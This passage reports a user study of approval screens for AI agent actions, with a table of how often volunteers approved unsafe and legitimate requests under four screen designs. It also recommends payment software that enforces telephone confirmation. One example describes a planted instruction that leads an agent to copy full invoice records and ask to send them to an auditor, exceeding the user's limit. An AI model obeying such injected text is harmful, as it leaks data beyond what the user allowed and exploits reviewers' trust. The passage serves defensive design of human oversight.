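Better approval screens help users judge an agent's requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one example, the user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full records into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless if it names only the tool and the recipient, because the user has permitted both.

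| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

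Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. Participants also knew their job was to review requests, and they saw far more unsafe ones than an accounts department would.

For an invoice from Alice's address with a new account number, a good approval screen would show the old and new accounts, the email that supplied the new one, and whether anyone had telephoned the supplier. But even with the best screen in the study, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe actions. If two approvers erred independently at that rate, both would approve about 6% of unsafe requests. The real figure would probably be higher, because a convincing email can fool both. The payment software should therefore refuse a new account until someone has recorded the telephone confirmation, even after someone has clicked "approve".
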